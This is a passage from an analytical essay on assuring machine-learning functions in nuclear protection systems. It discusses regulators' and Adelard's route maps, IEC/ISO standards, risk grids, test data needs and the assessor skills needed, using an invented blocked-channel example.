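Adelard includes defence in depth and diversity in its phase 1 work on architecture. But the list of priorities does not include the question of how often an ML layer fails on the same demands as a conventional one, and the blocked-channel calculation depends on the answer.

### What changed between 2021 and 2026

The first version of the route map, in ONR's 2021 study, had the same phase lengths and the same four areas of work: a regulatory framework, capability in industry and at ONR, architecture and data, and standards. Phase 1 was meant to take one or two years, but nearly five years later Adelard places the industry near the start of that phase. Both versions made the timing depend on outside progress, so the delay does not show that the plan was wrong, though it does show that "three to ten years" for critical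 systems is not a forecast.

The main technical change concerns how to grade a proposed use. In 2021, Adelard combined the importance of the safety function with the component's autonomy to give four illustrative levels of "assurance challenge". An advisory system for a highly critical function was at level 3, and a fully autonomous protection system at level 4. Adelard has since dropped fixed levels and added a separate question, whether anyone would notice a failure:

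| Effect of a failure on safety functions | Detectable failure | Undetectable failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low risk | Low risk |
| Minor | Low risk | Medium risk |
| Significant | Medium risk | High risk |

This is an improvement for protection functions, because the 2021 levels would not have distinguished an ML trip that fails with an obvious alarm from one that fails by silently displaying "no blockage".

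Standards have also advanced since 2021, when the international committee for AI standards had published very few documents and most of the relevant ones were drafts. Adelard acknowledges this progress but still considers AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessing a deployed system.

### What the standards cover

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards specifically for nuclear instrumentation. IEC 61513 adapts the general safety standard, IEC 61508, to nuclear plants. IEC 61226 sorts functions into categories by their importance to safety, with category A the most important. Developers follow IEC 60880 for category A software and IEC 62138 for categories B and C. For the blocked channel, these standards would help with the computer, the program that runs the model and the control of changes, but not with deciding how many start-up recordings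 are enough.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), published by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), recommends that owners start from existing standards. In its example, an AI system helps control-room operators make decisions. The owner would collect the standards for control rooms, software and classification, identify the requirements that do not fit an AI system, and manage the remaining risk, for instance with conventional equipment. The regulators concede that standards for nuclear AI do not give enough assurance where a failure would have serious consequences. They also think AI-specific standards for the nuclear industry are unlikely to be ready in the near future.

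The existing standards also cover software tools. The regulators ask whether a tool can introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. A training program is arguably such a tool, and a difficult one to accept, because it produces all of the model's behaviour and nobody can check all of it afterwards.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2024, deals directly with AI in safety systems. It divides AI technology into three classes. In class I, developers can apply existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can still identify the properties the technology needs and methods to achieve them. In class III, they cannot identify such properties and methods. A small decision tree might be in class I, while a neural network for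 the blocked channel would be in class II at best.

The document also has usage levels, which describe what the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the invented reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make decisions automatically | The ML function that orders a shutdown |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A diagnostic model in the protection system that only reports suspect sensors |
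| B1 and B2 | Used only while people develop the safety system, with or without automatic decisions in the resulting function | A tool that helps write the temperature trip's program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The fuel-saving controller, which may cause more demands |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of separation | An office assistant with no connection to the plant or its maintenance |

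As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, so an owner cannot claim to comply with it. It also leaves the hardest step to the user. Anyone who puts the blocked-channel network in class II has to name suitable methods, and nobody can calculate how most of those methods affect the pfd.

The committee has been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025. A technical specification has less authority than a full international standard, but it can contain requirements, which would give owners and assessors a common list to work from.

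Aviation has more detailed guidance on development. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on ML, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Developers define the operating domain, check that the data cover it and verify the trained model. They verify the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can alter its outputs. The blocked-channel developers would need this second check if the protection computer used less precise arithmetic than the training computer. However, EASA expected restrictions on ML in items at the two highest assurance levels, whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, until people have more experience with it. The guidance is therefore weakest for the functions most like a reactor trip. In November 2025, EASA began consulting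 on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

More standards would not necessarily help. Adelard lists a proliferation of poor standards as a possible obstacle. It wants the industry to discourage premature standards and agree on good practice until better ones mature. ONR's 2026 sandbox used an interim guide of this kind from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. The guide draws heavily on IEC 61508.

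### What the regulators have agreed

The joint paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC contains a grid that compares the consequences of an AI failure with the amount of autonomy:

| | People use the output to make decisions | The AI acts under supervision or with little human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3: people can check the output before using it, and must do so thoroughly | Region 4: there may be no time to check, so the AI has to work or more robust equipment has to limit the harm |
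| Failure has little or no direct effect on safety | Region 1: owners may have more flexibility | Region 2: owners have to maintain the model carefully, because people have less time to correct its errors |

The blocked-channel function is in region 4 and uses both options for that region. The temperature trip limits the harm in 999 of every 1,000 blockages, and the ML function has to work in most of the others.

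The regulators warn that an AI use in the lower half of the grid can still affect safety. In their example, an AI system analyses a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often and the reactor trips with it, placing more demands on the protection system. In the event tree, the AI has raised the starting frequency without changing any of the layers.

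The paper has no legal force. The three regulators state that it contains neither requirements nor guidance, and that if one country accepts an AI system, the others are not obliged to accept it.

Later work has mostly addressed other questions. In October 2024, NRC completed a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found that they were generally sufficient for AI but needed clarification in some areas. NRC is also working with French and German organisations on software that analyses written reports of plant events. The software may help analysts find past failures, but the project does not concern ML in a safety function. ONR reported in April 2026 that the IAEA was preparing a technical document on the safety and security implications of AI.

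The OECD NEA project came closer to addressing the blocked-channel problem. Its participants concluded that explainability is not enough for uses with serious safety consequences, and that defence in depth remains fundamental. They recommended working groups on verification standards, practical limits for AI, residual risk, training and common descriptions of data. They also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. For this use, according to Nuclear News, they stressed diverse and redundant barriers, such as physics models that corroborate the AI output. None of this gives an owner a method for showing that the barriers are diverse enough.

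### Recordings, simulators and failure records

Developers and independent testers both need recordings of real blockages to support the claimed pfd of the ML function. A hundred similar reactors sharing recordings would collect about ten blockages a year, enough after three years to support a pfd of 0.1 if the function detected them all. But the function also needs 29 tests on blockages that the temperature trip misses, and because the trip misses only one in 1,000, collecting them would take 2,900 years. Shared recordings are therefore most useful for checking whether a simulator is realistic, and records of partial blockages that cleared by themselves could be used for this too.

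Nuclear plants already collect large amounts of data for operation and maintenance, but they may not describe it in the same way. One plant might record flow every second, while another records an average over a minute. If nobody documents the difference, a model trained on both could learn to tell the plants apart instead of detecting blockages. This is the practical reason for the common data descriptions that the OECD NEA participants want.

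ONR's 2021 study recommends including extra rare events in both training and test data. This makes weaknesses easier to find, but engineers then have to reweight the results to match the operational profile.

A validated simulator supports the claim about blockages that the temperature trip misses, since no plant will record enough of them. The owner needs one simulator, and the independent testers should preferably have another. The industry has a good starting point in the NEA's joint research and experimental data projects, whose subjects include coolant behaviour, fuel behaviour and severe accidents (NEA, 2026). To test an ML function, however, the rig also needs the same kinds of sensor as the plant, in equivalent positions, and its operators have to keep the raw signals. Future experiments that did this could serve both conventional safety calculations and ML.

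Analysts who estimate joint failures need shared failure records as well. The NEA's database of common cause failures covers conventional equipment such as pumps, valves and diesel generators. An entry for an ML component would also need to record the model version, the inputs, the origin of the training data and how the other layers responded.

It is just as important to record how often the component worked. The regulators' paper refers readers to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports submitted by users. These reports can suggest hazards, but they cannot supply a pfd. Five reported misses could mean a pfd of 0.5 if there were ten demands, or 0.005 if there were 1,000. With no ML trips in service, a nuclear database would at first cover only advisory and other low-consequence systems. It would be useful for hazard analysis long before it could be used to calculate the probability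 of joint failures.

### Suppliers, testers and assessors

An owner who buys an ML function from a supplier remains legally responsible for the plant's safety. The owner has to know what data the supplier used in order to identify the function's weaknesses and check whether another component shares them. ONR expects intellectual property disputes when owners ask for this kind of evidence. If an owner bought an ML trip and an ML monitor from different companies that had trained their models on the same purchased recordings, the separate contracts and teams would make the two components look more independent than they are.

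This can be solved without publishing the data. An independent specialist could inspect both data sets in confidence, or the suppliers could answer specific questions, such as how many of the recorded blockages happened during start-up. The owner has to secure these rights, and notice of every update, in the contract, because the supplier has less reason to agree after the sale. Even then, a supplier that adapted somebody else's pretrained model may not know what data it was trained on. Adelard does not expect established techniques for checking an algorithm's supply chain until phase 2.

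Independent test teams support the claims about reliability and joint failure. In the UK, independent people already examine the software of safety systems, but a team for ML also needs its own stock of test blockages that the developers have never seen. If it has 300 blockages that the temperature trip misses, and each new model version needs 29 fresh ones, the stock is enough for ten versions. A few years of retraining could use it up, so the team needs continuing access to a rig or simulator to produce more.

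Assessors have to judge all five claims. ONR's 2021 study describes three levels at which the people responsible for an ML system might understand it:

1. They know how reliable it is in its intended use, how people measured this, what method it uses and whether it keeps learning.
2. They know in detail what the training data cover, and in general terms why the system makes its decisions.
3. They can follow individual decisions step by step, with reasons that a person can understand.

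Adelard considered the first two levels feasible in 2021 and the third beyond most commercial products. The second level would be enough to find the main weakness of the blocked-channel function, but only if the assessors understand both machine learning and reactor engineering. An ML specialist can see that the data contain no start-up recordings, and a reactor engineer knows that flow and temperature behave differently during start-up, but either could miss the problem when working alone.

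ONR wants this combination of knowledge in both owners and regulators, and says the skills to buy AI competently are limited in the nuclear sector. A small pool of experts also makes independence harder, because the same people may advise the developer, the owner and the regulator. The NEA is setting up a joint project for AI research and education. *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project* (NEA, 2026) reports that 67 representatives of 45 organisations met in January to review the project's scope and legal framework, so training was still some way off. Operators also need training in how the ML function fails and how to work without it.

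### How quickly to move towards safety functions

Adelard and ONR both favour a gradual approach. A model that predicts maintenance needs gives an owner practice in managing data, negotiating with suppliers, controlling updates and training staff, and most mistakes have financial rather than safety consequences. ONR also learns what to ask for. Without such experience, the owner would be testing both the technology and its own organisation for the first time on a safety function.

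There is pressure to move faster. In March 2026 the UK government accepted all 47 recommendations of its Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, including one for a programme to increase the use of digital technologies such as AI. NEA's *Harnessing AI to accelerate deployment and reduce costs for nuclear energy* (2026) describes a workshop in May at which more than 170 people discussed how to speed up deployment.

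The objection to relying on gradual deployment is that experience with low-consequence uses is mostly evidence about other models, data and conditions. A maintenance model could make 10,000 correct predictions without showing whether a different model detects a blocked channel. Its success might even do harm if it led operators and managers to trust ML in general. Adelard itself warns that uses with minimal direct risk can still erode skills and affect safety culture.

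More relevant experience comes from running the safety function itself with its output disconnected. Suppose 20 reactors do this for five years, which gives 100 reactor-years:

| Claim | Evidence after 100 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| False alarms are rare | About 3.15 billion checks |
| The function detects blockages | About 10 blockages, which support a pfd of at most 0.26 if it catches them all |
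| The function detects blockages that the temperature trip misses | About 0.01 blockages |

Five more years would barely change the last two rows. I think the objection is right about safety functions that respond to rare demands, but it is no reason to avoid low-consequence uses. Adelard treats what owners can claim from operating experience as a research question, which is compatible with this view.

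The disagreement matters most when an owner wants to move to a more critical use. A criterion based on years of trouble-free service would let the blocked-channel function into service without any relevant test, although it would be easy to apply. A regulator could require the evidence that the new use needs, such as tests with 29 blockages that the temperature trip misses, run on a simulator that engineers have checked against a rig. An owner with the right facilities might then meet the requirement sooner than one who waited to build up years of service.
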